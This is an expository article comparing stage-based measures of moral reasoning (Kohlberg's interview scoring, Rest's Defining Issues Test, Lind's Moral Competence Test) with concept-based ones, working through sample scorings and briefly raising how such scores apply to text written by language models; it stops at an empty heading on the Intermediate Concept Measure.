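# Scoring moral reasoning by concepts or by stages: how the measures work, how they are validated, and what happens when they are applied to AI text

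## Two ways of scoring an answer to a moral dilemma

Moral reasoning is the thinking people do when they work out or defend what someone ought to do. Psychologists usually study it with moral dilemmas, short stories in which every course of action has something against it. Respondents say what the character should do and why. To compare answers across people, ages or countries, researchers have to score each one, and there are two main ways to do this.

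A stage-based measure places a respondent's reasoning in a developmental sequence, whatever action the respondent favours. Most such measures descend from the work of the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. A concept-based measure scores which ethical concepts an answer uses, or how well it applies them, without assuming a developmental sequence. "Concept-based" is a descriptive label for several separate traditions, not the name of a school.

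### The Heinz dilemma and the six stages

Kohlberg's best-known dilemma concerns a man called Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist in their town has discovered a form of radium that might save her. He pays $200 for the radium and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Heinz borrows from everyone he knows but raises only about $1,000. The druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay the rest later, because he discovered the drug and wants to profit from it. Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. Respondents are asked whether he should have done that.

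An answer has two parts, the choice (steal or not) and the justification. A psychologist learns little from the choice alone. *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education* (Kohlberg, 1971) reports a survey in which 75 per cent of a representative sample of American adults called the theft wrong, though most said they might do it. Some may have been thinking of prison, others of the druggist's property, and others of what society would be like if desperate people helped themselves. Kohlberg therefore scored only the justification. After the first reply, his interviewers went on to ask whether Heinz had a right to the drug, whether he violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him (Crain, 1985, *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*).

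Kohlberg used interviews of this kind, at first with boys aged 10, 13 and 16, to define three levels of moral reasoning with two stages in each. At the preconventional level, a person judges right and wrong by the consequences for themselves and by who holds power. At the conventional level, they reason as a member of a family, group or nation and want to uphold its expectations. At the postconventional level, they reason from principles that could justify or criticise existing rules. The last column of the table shows one concept, the value of a human life, at each of the six stages.

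| Level | Stage | What makes an action right | Why a life matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | It obeys the powerful and avoids punishment | The person has status or possessions |
| Preconventional | 2 | It serves one's own needs, or repays a favour | The person is useful to themselves or others |
| Conventional | 3 | It shows good motives and wins approval | Family and friends love the person |
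| Conventional | 4 | It does one's duty and keeps social order | Life has a sacred place in a moral or religious order |
| Post-conventional | 5 | It respects rights and rules that a whole society could agree on | Everyone has a right to life, and the community's welfare depends on it |
| Post-conventional | 6 | It follows universal principles of justice | Every individual deserves respect |

Stage 6 has mostly been theoretical. Kohlberg and others could not find people who consistently reasoned at that level, and he came to think that his dilemmas did not separate Stage 5 from Stage 6. According to Crain, he removed Stage 6 from the scoring manual, at least temporarily, and scored all post-conventional answers as Stage 5.

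### Content and structure

The scheme depends on a distinction between content and structure. Content is what a person appeals to, such as life, law or loyalty. Structure is how the person organises those considerations, and from whose perspective. Kohlberg claimed that a scorer could read the structure of an answer more or less independently of its content.

One boy, Tommy, talked about the value of life at three ages. At ten he thought it better to save many unimportant people than one important person, because the many people would together own a lot of furniture. At thirteen, considering whether a doctor should end the life of a woman in pain, he pointed out that her husband could get a new wife, although "it's not really the same". At sixteen he said that a family is far more attached to a human being than to a dog. Kohlberg placed these answers at Stages 1, 2 and 3, although all three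 concern the same concept.

Kohlberg found the opposite case in Taiwan, where he asked boys about a man who could steal food for his starving wife. Many boys in a Taiwanese village said he should, because a funeral would cost him a lot. The Atayal, an aboriginal people, have more modest funerals, and boys in an Atayal village said he should steal because he needed his wife to cook for him. The content differs with local custom, but Kohlberg scored both answers at Stage 2 because both value the wife's life for its practical benefit to her husband.

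So a phrase alone does not show which stage a person is at. Crain notes that people at Stage 1 and Stage 4 both object that theft is against the law. When asked to elaborate, people at Stage 1 can add only that thieves go to jail, while people at Stage 4 can explain what would happen to a society in which people broke laws whenever they felt they had a good reason. Similarly, people at both Stage 4 and Stage 5 may speak of a "right to life", but at Stage 4 they base it on the authority of their religion or society, and at Stage 5 on their own attempt to work out what any society ought to protect.

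Kohlberg had another reason for distrusting content. He mocked the habit of defining good character by a list of approved traits, which he called the "bag of virtues". Nearly everybody approves of honesty and integrity, but people disagree about which acts the words cover, and one observer may see integrity where another sees stubbornness. The same objection applies to any concept-based measure that merely counts words.

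It is less damaging to a measure of how people apply a concept to a case, and there is a good argument for such measures. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, argue that Kohlberg's stages describe moral thinking so coarsely and abstractly that a person may be unable to deduce from them what to do in a particular situation. A doctor deciding what to tell a patient uses intermediate concepts such as informed consent or confidentiality, which are more specific than justice and more general than a rule in a professional code. Knowing the doctor's stage does not show whether she can apply these concepts.

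Researchers also differ on where content stops and structure begins. Kohlberg treated social institutions as content and tried to look past them. Rest and colleagues, who built their own test on his theory, treat a person's conception of institutions and social roles as the structure. Psychologists who study social cognition use even more concrete structures, such as expectations about particular kinds of people. Scorers can also mix content with structure in practice. For *Layers of Structure*, a study in a Jean Piaget Society periodical, Theo Dawson (2001) asked expert scorers to think aloud. One of them gave a passage Stage 3 because its central concern was care, which is a judgment about content. Dawson also points out that the stage in Kohlberg's system does not formally depend on which concept a respondent uses, yet scorers assign it by matching the answer with model arguments that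 are full of concepts.

### One answer, coded twice

An invented example makes the difference easier to see. The coding that follows is an illustration, not an official scoring.

> Heinz should steal the drug, because his wife's life is at stake. Stealing is against the law, and that counts against it. But when he married her he promised to look after her. Any good husband would do the same, and people who knew them would understand.

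A concept-based coder would record three concepts: life and promise in favour of the theft, and law against it. A stage-based scorer would look for the sentence that shows how the answer connects these considerations. The first three sentences could appear at almost any stage. The fourth appeals to what a good husband does and to the understanding of people around him, which points to Stage 3.

Now change one sentence at a time, leaving the other three as they were.

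| Version | New sentence | Concepts | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Life, law, promise | 3 |
| Fourth sentence replaced | "Someone choosing the laws and promises people should live by, without knowing whose life would be in danger, would put the life first." | Life, law, promise | 5 |
| Second sentence replaced | "The druggist discovered the drug and it belongs to him, and that counts against it." | Life, property, promise | 3 |

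With the new fourth sentence, the list of concepts stays as it was and each concept stays on the same side. The perspective is different. The writer now stands outside any existing society and considers what its rules ought to be. (The device of choosing rules without knowing one's own position comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In theory it belongs to Stage 6, but it would count as Stage 5 for the reason given above.)

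The new second sentence does not change the stage, because the answer still depends on what a good husband would do. But it does change the reason for objecting to the theft. If the law changed, someone who objects only that stealing is illegal might drop the objection, while someone who objects that the drug is the druggist's property might not.

Actual scoring is more demanding with either method. If a concept-based measure grades how a concept is used, as well as whether it appears, a scorer might consider whether a wedding vow can oblige someone to commit burglary. A careful stage scorer would want more than four sentences. One scorer in Dawson's study read a remark that education makes life "richer" and opens the mind. He thought these ideas could belong to a higher stage if fully formed, but he would not credit the speaker with that stage based on a fragment. Dawson also warns that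 a speaker may repeat a concept without the reasoning that normally goes with it. The rewritten fourth sentence could be a case of this. It raises the answer by two stages, but anyone who had read a summary of Rawls could have written it.

### Writing reasons and choosing them

The invented answer is the kind collected by a production measure, in which respondents write or speak their own reasons and a scorer then codes them. In a recognition measure, respondents rate or rank reasons that the test's designers wrote. Stage-based and concept-based measures can each take either form. Kohlberg's interview is a stage-based production measure, and the Defining Issues Test (DIT) of the psychologist James Rest is a stage-based recognition measure. The Intermediate Concept Measure (ICM) is a concept-based recognition measure, in which respondents judge ready-made actions and justifications.

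Rest and colleagues defend recognition tasks because people can report the products of their thinking but not the mental operations that produced them. They argue that an interview gives respondents credit only for what they can put into words, and they think this is one reason Kohlberg's interview so seldom finds reasoning at Stages 5 and 6. Their argument is reasonable, since most people can follow a better argument than they can construct. But it is just as reasonable to worry that a respondent may choose a sentence because it sounds impressive. Production and recognition scores are therefore evidence of different abilities, even when both are labelled "post-conventional".

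### From the score to the respondent

A stage score is a claim about a person's level of moral development. Kohlberg held that people go through the stages one at a time and always in the same order, so in his theory a Stage 5 score implies that the respondent was earlier at Stage 4. The score is also a ranking, since Kohlberg thought the later stages more adequate as moral thinking. There is some evidence that other people rank the stages the same way. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, had 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students sort statements typical of the stages by moral sophistication. Individuals varied a great deal, but in the ordering that fitted best, each stage ranked above the one before. This supports the order of the statements but does not show that people pass through the stages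 in that order.

Rest and colleagues make a more modest claim. They see development as a gradual shift in how often a person uses simpler and more complex forms of reasoning, rather than as a move from one stage to the next. They still think this development runs from worse reasoning to better.

A concept score describes which concepts a respondent has and how he or she uses them. It implies nothing about earlier stages. Its weakness is that an answer that never mentions consent may come from someone who lacks the concept or from someone who saw no need to use it. If the measure also grades quality, someone has to decide what counts as good use. Stage-based measures have the same problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, Kohlberg annoyed many philosophers by appearing to present Kant's ethics as the natural endpoint of human development and its rivals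 as lesser achievements.

Two standard checks for either kind of score are reliability and construct validity. Reliability is the consistency of the measurement. For coded answers, its main form is inter-rater agreement, the degree to which independent scorers give the same response the same score. Kohlberg had other judges separately score a sample of his interviews and compared the results. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Scorers can agree without the score being valid. For example, two people counting how often the word "law" appears would agree almost perfectly, but they might be measuring only vocabulary.

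Construct validity needs evidence from outside the text. Rest and colleagues list what they would expect of a measure of moral judgment:

- it separates groups that differ in age and education;
- scores rise when researchers follow the same people over time;
- scores correlate with other measures of cognitive capacity;
- scores respond to moral education;
- scores go together with behaviour and professional decisions;
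- scores predict political attitudes and choices;
- the measure is reliable.

Nearly all of these expectations concern a person with an age, an education and a life outside the test.

Researchers now also score text written by large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a computer program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write a fluent answer to almost any question. Most LLMs also go through alignment training, which adjusts their answers toward those that human or AI raters prefer. An LLM can also do the scoring, and one that scores the text of another model or of a person is called an LLM judge.

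A model can produce all three versions of the invented answer on request, and a scorer can code them as before. But a model has no years of schooling and does not mature between two interviews, so several of the checks that support human respondents' scores have no obvious counterpart. Researchers can still test whether a model's answers are related to its behavior. For both people and AI systems, we need evidence that justifies drawing conclusions about an author from the score on a text.

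## How stage-based measures produce a score

Kohlberg, Rest and the German psychologist Georg Lind all built measures on the same six stages, but their scores mean different things. Kohlberg's score is an average stage. Rest's is the share of a respondent's preferences that go to the highest stages. Lind's measures how far people judge arguments by their stage even when the arguments go against their own opinion, so it doesn't place people at a level.

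### Standard Issue Scoring

In Kohlberg's early studies, a scorer read a whole interview and decided which stage fitted it best. He and his colleagues revised this method several times. In 1987 Anne Colby and Kohlberg published the final version, Standard Issue Scoring, in a manual called *The Measurement of Moral Judgment*. It replaces the overall impression with a series of smaller decisions:

1. Divide the interview by issue. There are six issues (life, law, conscience, contract, authority and punishment), and each dilemma sets two of them against each other. For Heinz they are life and law. Every reason for stealing the drug goes under life and every reason against goes under law, whatever the reason mentions.
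2. Identify the norm and the element in each argument. The norm is the value the respondent appeals to, such as property or the bond between husband and wife. The element is the respondent's ground for caring about it, such as a duty, a right, the consequences for a group, or what a good person would do.
3. Find the criterion judgments in the manual that deal with the same issue, norm and element, and compare the argument with them. A criterion judgment is a model argument tied to a stage.
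4. If the argument makes the same point from the same perspective, give it the stage of that criterion judgment.
5. Combine the stages for each issue, and then for the whole interview.

The invented answer about Heinz ends, "Any good husband would do the same, and people who knew them would understand." The scorer would file this under life because it supports the theft. The norm is the marriage bond, and the element is good character. It would match a Stage 3 criterion judgment about how a caring husband behaves. The sentence "Stealing is against the law, and that counts against it" would go under law, but the scorer could not score it because it contains a norm without a reason. The interviewer would have to ask why the law matters.

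Norms and elements are concept codes, so a researcher who stopped after the second step would have a fairly detailed concept-based record of the interview. The scorer uses the codes to find the relevant part of the manual, but they do not determine the stage. Suppose one respondent says that Heinz has a duty to his wife because he loves her, and another says that he has a duty because he took on a legal and social responsibility when he married. Both appeal to the marriage bond and speak of duty, but the first argument would probably match a Stage 3 judgment and the second a Stage 4 judgment.

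The manual is long enough to need an index. According to Dawson's Jean Piaget Society article, the form that includes the Heinz dilemma has 219 criterion judgments, which cover that dilemma and one about a boy called Joe, whose father breaks a promise. The manual still cannot contain every moral argument, and Dawson thinks it virtually impossible to list all the concepts people might use in any field. If a respondent makes a good argument that nobody in Kohlberg's sample made, the scorer has to decide which criterion judgment it resembles, with less help from the manual.

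The criterion judgments came from interviews with seven of the boys whom Kohlberg had followed since the 1950s. Each boy had given six interviews, four years apart. Kohlberg's team discussed every interview at length and gave it an overall stage, using an earlier version of the scoring system. They then took examples for the manual from the boys' answers to each dilemma. A match therefore means an answer resembles one the team had already placed at that stage. Using only seven boys left the others' interviews for testing the finished manual. The test was not fully independent, however, because Kohlberg had been refining the stages themselves as each round of interviews with the whole group came in.

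The youngest boys were ten years old at their first interview. Dawson suspects they were already too advanced to supply good examples of the lowest stages. At the other end, the manual has no criteria for Stage 6, the highest stage.

### The weighted average

The final step produces a number, the weighted average score. Multiply each stage by the percentage of the respondent's scored reasoning that falls there, and add the results:

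> Weighted average = (1 × p₁) + (2 × p₂) + (3 × p₃) + (4 × p₄) + (5 × p₅)

Here p₁ is the percentage at Stage 1, and so on. If 60 per cent of the reasoning is at Stage 4 and 40 per cent at Stage 3, the score is (4 × 60) + (3 × 40) = 360. Scores can range from 100 to 500.

The average does not show how the reasoning is distributed. A respondent with 30 per cent at Stage 5 and 70 per cent at Stage 3 would also score 360. In Kohlberg's theory this profile should hardly exist, since nobody can reach Stage 5 without going through Stage 4. So it makes sense to report the distribution along with the score. Kohlberg also used a label that combined a major and a minor stage, which in the first case would be Stage 4 with some Stage 3.

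*Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997) points out that even labelling a stage as major depends on quantities, because a scorer first has to count how much of the interview falls at each stage. Kohlberg's interviews, like everyone else's, contained mixtures of stages, although he believed the stages were distinct.

In *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires*, Lind (2021) argues that Colby and Kohlberg gave up too much to arrive at their final system. He recalls that Kohlberg originally defined moral judgment as a capacity to decide and act on one's own internal principles. On that definition, a scorer should look at the whole pattern of a person's answers, but grading each argument separately hides that pattern. Lind also complains that the revised interview no longer tested an ability, because it dropped the counterarguments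 that early interviewers had used to challenge respondents.

He is right that something was lost, because a respondent who defends a principle under pressure has shown more than one who merely states it. But an overall impression is very hard to check, and two scorers who disagree about a whole interview may never find out why. Matching arguments to criterion judgments at least lets them point to the sentence they disagree about.

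### Gibbs's short written measure

John Gibbs, who had worked with Kohlberg on the scoring system, made a much shorter production measure without dilemmas. His Sociomoral Reflection Measure – Short Form (SRM-SF), from 1992, has eleven written questions about matters such as keeping promises, telling the truth, saving a life and obeying the law. Respondents mark how important each one is and write why. A scorer places each reason at one of four stages or between two of them, and the overall score is the average.

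The SRM-SF has no Stage 5. Gibbs regards Stages 3 and 4 as mature moral judgment, and post-conventional reasoning as a kind of philosophical reflection that many mature adults never take up. A person can therefore score near the top of the SRM-SF scale but near the middle of Kohlberg's.

The importance marks and the written reasons provide separate evidence. Two people can both call keeping a promise very important, one because people who break promises get into trouble and the other because friends need to trust each other. *Assessing Moral Judgment Maturity Using the Sociomoral Reflection Measure* presents a later "objective" version that keeps both components (valuing and reasoning) but replaces the written reasons with ready-made ones. In its first study, of 1,583 Dutch adolescents and adults, each component formed a single scale.

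### The DIT: rating, ranking and the P score

Rest wanted to eliminate the scorer. Kohlberg encouraged the project but compared it to alchemy, because getting a developmental score from a multiple-choice test seemed to him like turning lead into gold.

The original DIT has six dilemmas, including Heinz. The revised DIT-2 has five. In one, a father considers stealing food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it, and in another, a reporter has to decide whether to publish a damaging story about a political candidate. After reading each dilemma, respondents say what the character should do, or that they cannot decide. They then rate how important each of twelve items would be in making the decision, and rank the four most important.

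Most items are questions or fragments, not complete arguments. The items below are invented, but they show the main types.

| Invented item for the story about the hoarded food | Type |
|---|---|
| "Wouldn't any loving father do this for his children?" | Stages 2 and 3 |
| "Does the law protect what is in the warehouse?" | Stage 4 |
| "What way of sharing food in a famine could everyone in the village accept?" | Post-conventional |
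| "Is the essence of hunger prior to the symmetry of ownership?" | Meaningless |

The P score uses only the rankings. A post-conventional item earns 4 points if the respondent ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth. Other items earn nothing. Each dilemma therefore offers at most 10 points, and the five dilemmas of the DIT-2 offer 50. The formula is:

> P = 100 × (points for post-conventional items ÷ total ranking points)

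Here is the calculation for an invented respondent.

| Dilemma | Ranks given to post-conventional items | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Father and hoarded food | First, third | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Reporter and candidate | Second | 3 |
| School board meeting | First, second, fourth | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 |
| Doctor and dying patient | None | 0 |
| Student demonstration | Second, fourth | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Total | | 21 |

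The P score is 100 × 21/50 = 42. This means that 42 per cent of the ranking points went to post-conventional considerations among those the test designers wrote, not that 42 per cent of the respondent's moral thinking is post-conventional.

The 4-3-2-1 weights are a convention. If every rank counted equally, this respondent would score 40, since eight of the twenty ranked items are post-conventional. Rest and colleagues mention other weightings, including 7-6-4-1. On the original DIT the highest possible score is 95, not 100, because some dilemmas have fewer than four post-conventional items. If a respondent leaves a rank blank, the scorer subtracts that rank's points from the divisor. A missing third rank on the six-dilemma version means dividing by 58 instead of 60.

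The P score is easy to calculate by hand. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the manual for the original DIT contains instructions for the P score only, and researchers who want other scores must use the Center's scoring service.

### What the N2 score adds

The P score leaves out much of the information a respondent gives. The respondent above gave 29 ranking points to items that were not post-conventional, and P would be 42 whether those points all went to keeping the law or all went to helping friends and relatives. The score also leaves out the ratings.

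Rest's group spent years looking for a better index than P. One of their researchers, Jean Evens, used a pool of more than 58,000 completed tests to work out how much weight each item should have. She built dozens of indexes, but all of them did worse than P. The solution came partly from Lind, who had noticed in the 1970s that the gap between people's ratings of high-stage and low-stage items was wider among university students than among high school students. Rest's group found a similar pattern in dental students, who gave more weight to post-conventional items after a course and rejected Stage 2 and 3 items more firmly.

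The N2 score combines both changes. It starts with almost the same ranking score as P and adds a measure of discrimination, D:

> D = (average rating of post-conventional items − average rating of Stage 2 and 3 items) ÷ standard deviation of the respondent's ratings of all these items
>
> N2 = P + 3D, adjusted to the same average and spread as P

The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary. Dividing by it adjusts for the fact that some people use the whole rating scale and others stay near the middle. Suppose two respondents both give post-conventional items an average rating of 4.0 out of 5, and both have a standard deviation of 1.0. One gives the Stage 2 and 3 items an average of 2.5, so D is 1.5. The other gives them 3.8, so D is 0.2. If their P scores are equal, the first respondent will still have the higher N2.

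Rest and colleagues multiply D by three so that it counts as much as P, because they report that its spread across respondents is about a third of P's. That cannot be right if P is the percentage worked out above, since D can hardly exceed 2 in either direction, while P scores commonly differ by tens of points. The weight makes sense if P enters the formula on a smaller scale, such as the average number of points per dilemma. Anyone calculating N2 from the published description would need to check the scale of P first.

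The rules for missing data are also stricter. A blank rank earns no points, and the researchers discard the whole test if a respondent leaves out the rankings for more than one dilemma.

Neither index uses the ratings of Stage 4 items, so these items lower a score only by taking ranks that might have gone to post-conventional items.

To choose between the indexes, Rest's group applied both to data from well-known DIT studies to see which showed the expected results more strongly. In four studies of ethics teaching, with a total of 502 students, they compared scores before and after the course. The test statistic for the change was 11.20 with P and 13.94 with N2, and it was larger with N2 in each study. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* now describes P as largely replaced by N2.

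This is a sensible way to pick an index, but it makes it harder to use the same results later as evidence of validity. The group tried dozens of formulas and kept one that gave the trends their theory predicts. One of the four teaching studies was the dental-student study that first suggested N2. The other three are better evidence, although the improvement in one was small (3.86 against 3.55). Finding out how much of N2's advantage is real would require new data.

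### Items that sound impressive and mean nothing

Every dilemma in the DIT includes meaningless items written in lofty, complicated language, to catch respondents who choose items for their impressive wording. A respondent who understands the fragment about sharing food in a famine can fill in the rest of the argument, but one who doesn't can judge it only by its style, and may find a meaningless item just as attractive.

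The scoring service also checks for random answers, missing answers, answers that do not distinguish between items, and signs that the respondent was doing something other than judging moral importance. It combines the problems it finds into a total, and researchers discard the test if the total is above 200.

The meaningless items identify people who cannot tell sense from nonsense. They are less useful for identifying people who can tell the difference but do not reason the way they answer. A student who has taken an ethics course may recognise "What could everyone accept?" as something the lecturer would approve of, rank it first and reject the nonsense. The score could reflect familiarity with a style of argument or real understanding, and the rankings alone cannot show which.

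### Three schemas instead of six stages

Rest's group eventually stopped describing the DIT as a measure of stages. They replaced the stages with three schemas, their term for general patterns of understanding that people form from experience and use to interpret new situations. If a fragment fits a schema the respondent already has, it seems to make sense and to matter.

| Schema | Kohlberg's stages | How it settles a moral question |
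|---|---|---|
| Personal Interest | 2 and 3 | By what the people involved, and those close to them, stand to gain or lose |
| Maintaining Norms | 4 | By established rules, roles and authorities that apply to everyone |
| Postconventional | 5 and 6 | By ideals that people can share, and that are open to argument and criticism |

The DIT merges Stages 2 and 3 because items written for the two stages formed a single factor, meaning that people tended to rate them alike. Kohlberg had placed the two stages on different levels, with selfish bargains at Stage 2 and concern for a friend's feelings at Stage 3. But the DIT requires the reading ability of a twelve-year-old, and most respondents may have already stopped using either kind of reasoning to decide how a society should work. The test therefore provides very little evidence about how the two develop in childhood.

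Rest and colleagues see the step from Personal Interest to Maintaining Norms as the discovery of society. Adolescents realise that they have to cooperate with people who are neither relatives nor friends, and that laws and institutions make this possible. Respondents who use the Postconventional schema go on to ask whether those laws and institutions are fair.

The group also wanted to avoid Kohlberg's commitment to one school of philosophy. His Stage 6 closely resembles Rawls's theory, and philosophers have never agreed on a single fundamental principle of morality. Rest and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who served on a US commission on research with human subjects. Its eleven members could agree on particular cases but not on the principles that justified their conclusions. The Postconventional schema therefore includes utilitarians, libertarians and communitarians as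 well as followers of Rawls, as long as they appeal to ideals that others could share and are willing to defend them, but it excludes anyone who treats a religious command as beyond question.

Rest and colleagues also disagreed with Kohlberg about content. Colby and Kohlberg had tried to remove the content from an answer to reach the mental operations underneath. Rest and colleagues doubted that this could work because they think that people cannot report those operations and that describing an answer more abstractly does not bring a scorer any closer to them. They therefore left some content in the schemas. For example, reasoning with the Maintaining Norms schema partly means holding certain beliefs about law, authority and social order.

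A test that leaves content in may partly measure beliefs about law and authority, so a change in someone's politics could change their score without any change in how well they reason. Rest and colleagues reply that the left and the right each include both conventional and post-conventional thinkers.

With the three schemas, respondents again receive something like a stage label. The scoring service sorts them into seven types by which schema they prefer and how clearly they prefer it. Three types are "consolidated", with a definite preference for one schema, and four are "transitional". A person may move back and forth between consolidated and transitional types as they develop.

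### The Moral Competence Test

Lind built his measure around giving credit to arguments against one's own decision, which DIT respondents never have to do. He defines moral competence as the ability to solve problems and conflicts on the basis of moral principles, through thinking and discussion, instead of through violence, deceit or submission to others. People who can do this should be able to recognise when an opponent's argument is good and when an ally's is bad.

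The Moral Competence Test, formerly the Moral Judgment Test, has two dilemmas. Roma Kriaučiūnienė and Lind describe one of them in Ethics in Progress (2021). Workers suspect that their managers are secretly listening to employees' conversations. The managers deny it, and the union will not act without proof. Two workers break into the offices and take recordings that prove the suspicion. Respondents say how far they agree with the two workers, then rate six arguments for the break-in and six against it, from −4 (strongly reject) to +4 (strongly accept). One argument for it is that trust and personal dignity matter more than the good of the company, and one against is that law and order would be in danger if everyone behaved like this.

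For each side of each dilemma, Lind wrote one argument at each of Kohlberg's six stages and had experts on the stages check them. Two dilemmas with two sides each make 24 arguments to rate. Because every stage appears equally often on each side, researchers can separate the effect of an argument's stage from the effect of the side it supports.

The C-index, or C-score, is the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that goes with the stage of the arguments:

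> C = 100 × 4 × Σ(mₖ − m)² ÷ Σ(xᵢ − m)²

Here each xᵢ is one of the 24 ratings, m is their average, and mₖ is the average of the four ratings for stage k. The upper sum covers the six stages, and the lower one covers all 24 ratings. Three invented respondents show how the formula works.

| How the respondent rates the arguments | C |
|---|---|
| +3 for every argument on their own side, −3 for every argument on the other | 0 |
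| +2 for their own side and −2 for the other, then one point more for Stages 5 and 6 and one point less for Stages 1 and 2 | 14 |
| −3, −2, −1, +1, +2 and +3 for Stages 1 to 6, on both sides | 100 |

For the second respondent, the differences between stages contribute 16 to the total variation and the differences between sides contribute 96, so C is 100 × 16/112, or about 14. This person prefers better arguments, but cares much more about which side an argument supports. According to Lind, average scores are rarely above 30.

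A person can therefore prefer high-stage arguments without having a high C-score. Kriaučiūnienė and Lind tested students in Lithuania who were training as language teachers. On average, the students liked Stage 5 and 6 arguments best and Stage 1 and 2 arguments least, as Kohlberg's theory predicts, yet their average C-score was rather low. Lind also reports that people told to fake their answers can raise their apparent preference for higher stages but not their C-scores.

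Because the formula squares the differences between stages, C does not depend on their direction. If the third respondent reversed every rating, consistently preferring Stage 1 arguments to Stage 6 arguments on both sides, C would still be 100. Lind measures stage preferences separately, from the average rating of each stage, and finds that people with higher C-scores also prefer the higher stages more clearly. This is good evidence about groups, but an unusual respondent's C-score could be badly misleading on its own, so no C-score should be interpreted without the six stage averages.

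Lind's claim to measure people by their own principles is also problematic, because although respondents supply the ratings, Kohlberg's stages determine which arguments count as equal in quality. Someone who cares above all about privacy might accept any argument that protects it, on either side and in either dilemma. If those arguments belong to different stages, C will be low, even though the person has applied one principle consistently. The same happens to a respondent who thinks an argument is strong in one dilemma and irrelevant in the other.

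Rest and colleagues tried Lind's C-index on DIT data and found no improvement over P. This is weak evidence against the index, because the DIT lacks the matched arguments for and against the respondent's decision that the index needs to measure what Lind intended. Lind also says that researchers should use his test to study moral competence and evaluate teaching methods, never to judge individual people.

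## How concept-based measures produce a score

Lind's formula still takes its idea of a good argument from Kohlberg's stages. Concept-based measures have no developmental sequence to rely on, and their scores take one of three forms. A profile shows how much a person relies on each kind of concept. An agreement score shows how closely a person's choices match those of experts. A rubric mark shows how well a piece of writing identifies and applies the concepts that matter in a case. Nobody has to decide what a good profile looks like, but agreement scores and rubric marks are grades, so somebody has to set the standard.

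### Profiles

The best-known profile developed from the psychologist Carol Gilligan's objection to Kohlberg. She argued that his theory ranks abstract, principled reasoning as the highest kind of moral judgment and penalises people who focus on how a decision will affect the people involved and their relationships. She called the first orientation justice and the second care.

In 1983 Gilligan's colleague Nona Lyons published a method for coding justice and care in interviews. Her respondents described a moral conflict from their own lives. The coder goes through the transcript and marks every consideration, meaning every idea the respondent presents as bearing on the problem. Duties, commitments, rules and fairness count as justice. Other people's welfare, the wish to prevent hurt and the need to maintain a relationship count as care. The coder does this separately for how the respondent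 saw the problem, how they resolved it and how they judged the result, and then works out whether justice or care predominates.

Suppose a nurse recalls finding a colleague drunk at work. She mentions that she had promised to report such things and that other nurses had lost their jobs for less. She also mentions that a patient could have been hurt, that her colleague was going through a divorce, and that they had to keep working together. The coder would record the first two as justice considerations and the other three as care considerations, so her reasoning would be scored as 60 per cent care. But she may have reported her colleague because of the promise and given the other four considerations very little weight. The percentage shows what she thought about, but it can be a poor guide to the reasons for her decision.

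When respondents choose their own conflicts, their choice also affects their profiles. People will probably mention fairness if they talk about dividing an inheritance and care if they talk about a sick parent. *The moral justification scale* (2000) describes a test that deals with this problem by giving everyone the same six vignettes, two about justice, two about care, and two that combine them. The scoring is objective, so no coder has to interpret an answer, and each respondent receives a Care score and a Justice score. Expert judges checked that the material represented the two orientations. Neither score was significantly related to a standard measure of the tendency to give socially approved answers.

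Separate scores for care and justice also allow someone to be high on both or low on both. In a count like the nurse's, the two percentages must add up to 100, so one can rise only if the other falls.

The business researchers Eric Reidenbach and Donald Robin built a profile of a different kind, the Multidimensional Ethics Scale, which they published in its short form in 1990. Respondents read about something a business has done and rate the act on seven-point scales that run between opposites such as "fair" and "unfair". Reidenbach and Robin drew their original items from five approaches to ethics: theories of justice, duty-based ethics (deontology), utilitarianism, egoism and relativism. When they analysed people's ratings, the items did not stay in those five groups. Eight survived, in three new ones:

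| Dimension | What respondents rate | Invented ratings (7 is worst) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral equity | Whether the act is fair, just, morally right, and acceptable to one's family | 6, 6, 7, 5 | 6 |
| Relativism | Whether it is acceptable in one's culture, and by tradition | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Contractualism | Whether it breaks an unspoken promise or an unwritten contract | 6, 4 | 5 |

The invented ratings could come from someone who has read about a car salesman falsely telling an elderly customer that the cheapest model is sold out. This respondent thinks the lie is unfair, but also thinks people expect that sort of thing from car salesmen.

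The profile depends as much on the act being judged as on the respondent. It shows how a person judges the lie when an item supplies the words "unwritten contract", but not whether they would have thought of a contract unprompted. It also cannot show which ethical theory a person follows. People who call an act unjust nearly always call it wrong as well, which is presumably why items from different theories ended up in the same group. No utilitarian items remain, so someone who objected to the lie only because of its consequences would have none to mark.

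### The Intermediate Concept Measure

The Intermediate Concept Measure (ICM) was designed to assess whether a person has used a concept well, which profiles do not show. It is based on a theory of three levels of moral thinking.

General schemas, which the DIT measures, are the most abstract level. Professional codes are the most concrete and tell people what to do in clearly defined situations. Intermediate concepts fall between the two, and professionals have to interpret them before applying them. Thoma, Derryberry and Crowson (2013) give informed consent, privacy and professional autonomy as examples in *Describing and testing an intermediate concept measure of adolescent moral thinking*.

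*From Workshop to E-Learning* (Roche, Thoma and Wingfield, 2014) explains how the levels work together in pharmacy. A pharmacist with a problem usually looks first to the law and the professional code. If they do not provide a satisfactory plan, she turns to intermediate concepts such as confidentiality or the patient's best interests. She falls back on general schemas when more specific ways of interpreting the situation fail or conflict.

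In *"Intermediate" Concepts and the Connection to Moral Education*, Bebeau and Thoma (1999) recommended that each profession have its own test at this middle level, and they began with dentistry. Versions now exist for several other groups, including adolescents and army officers. According to the University of Alabama's *About the Intermediate Concepts Measures (ICM)*, researchers can also have a version made for their own setting, such as a law school.

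#### The dilemma and the options

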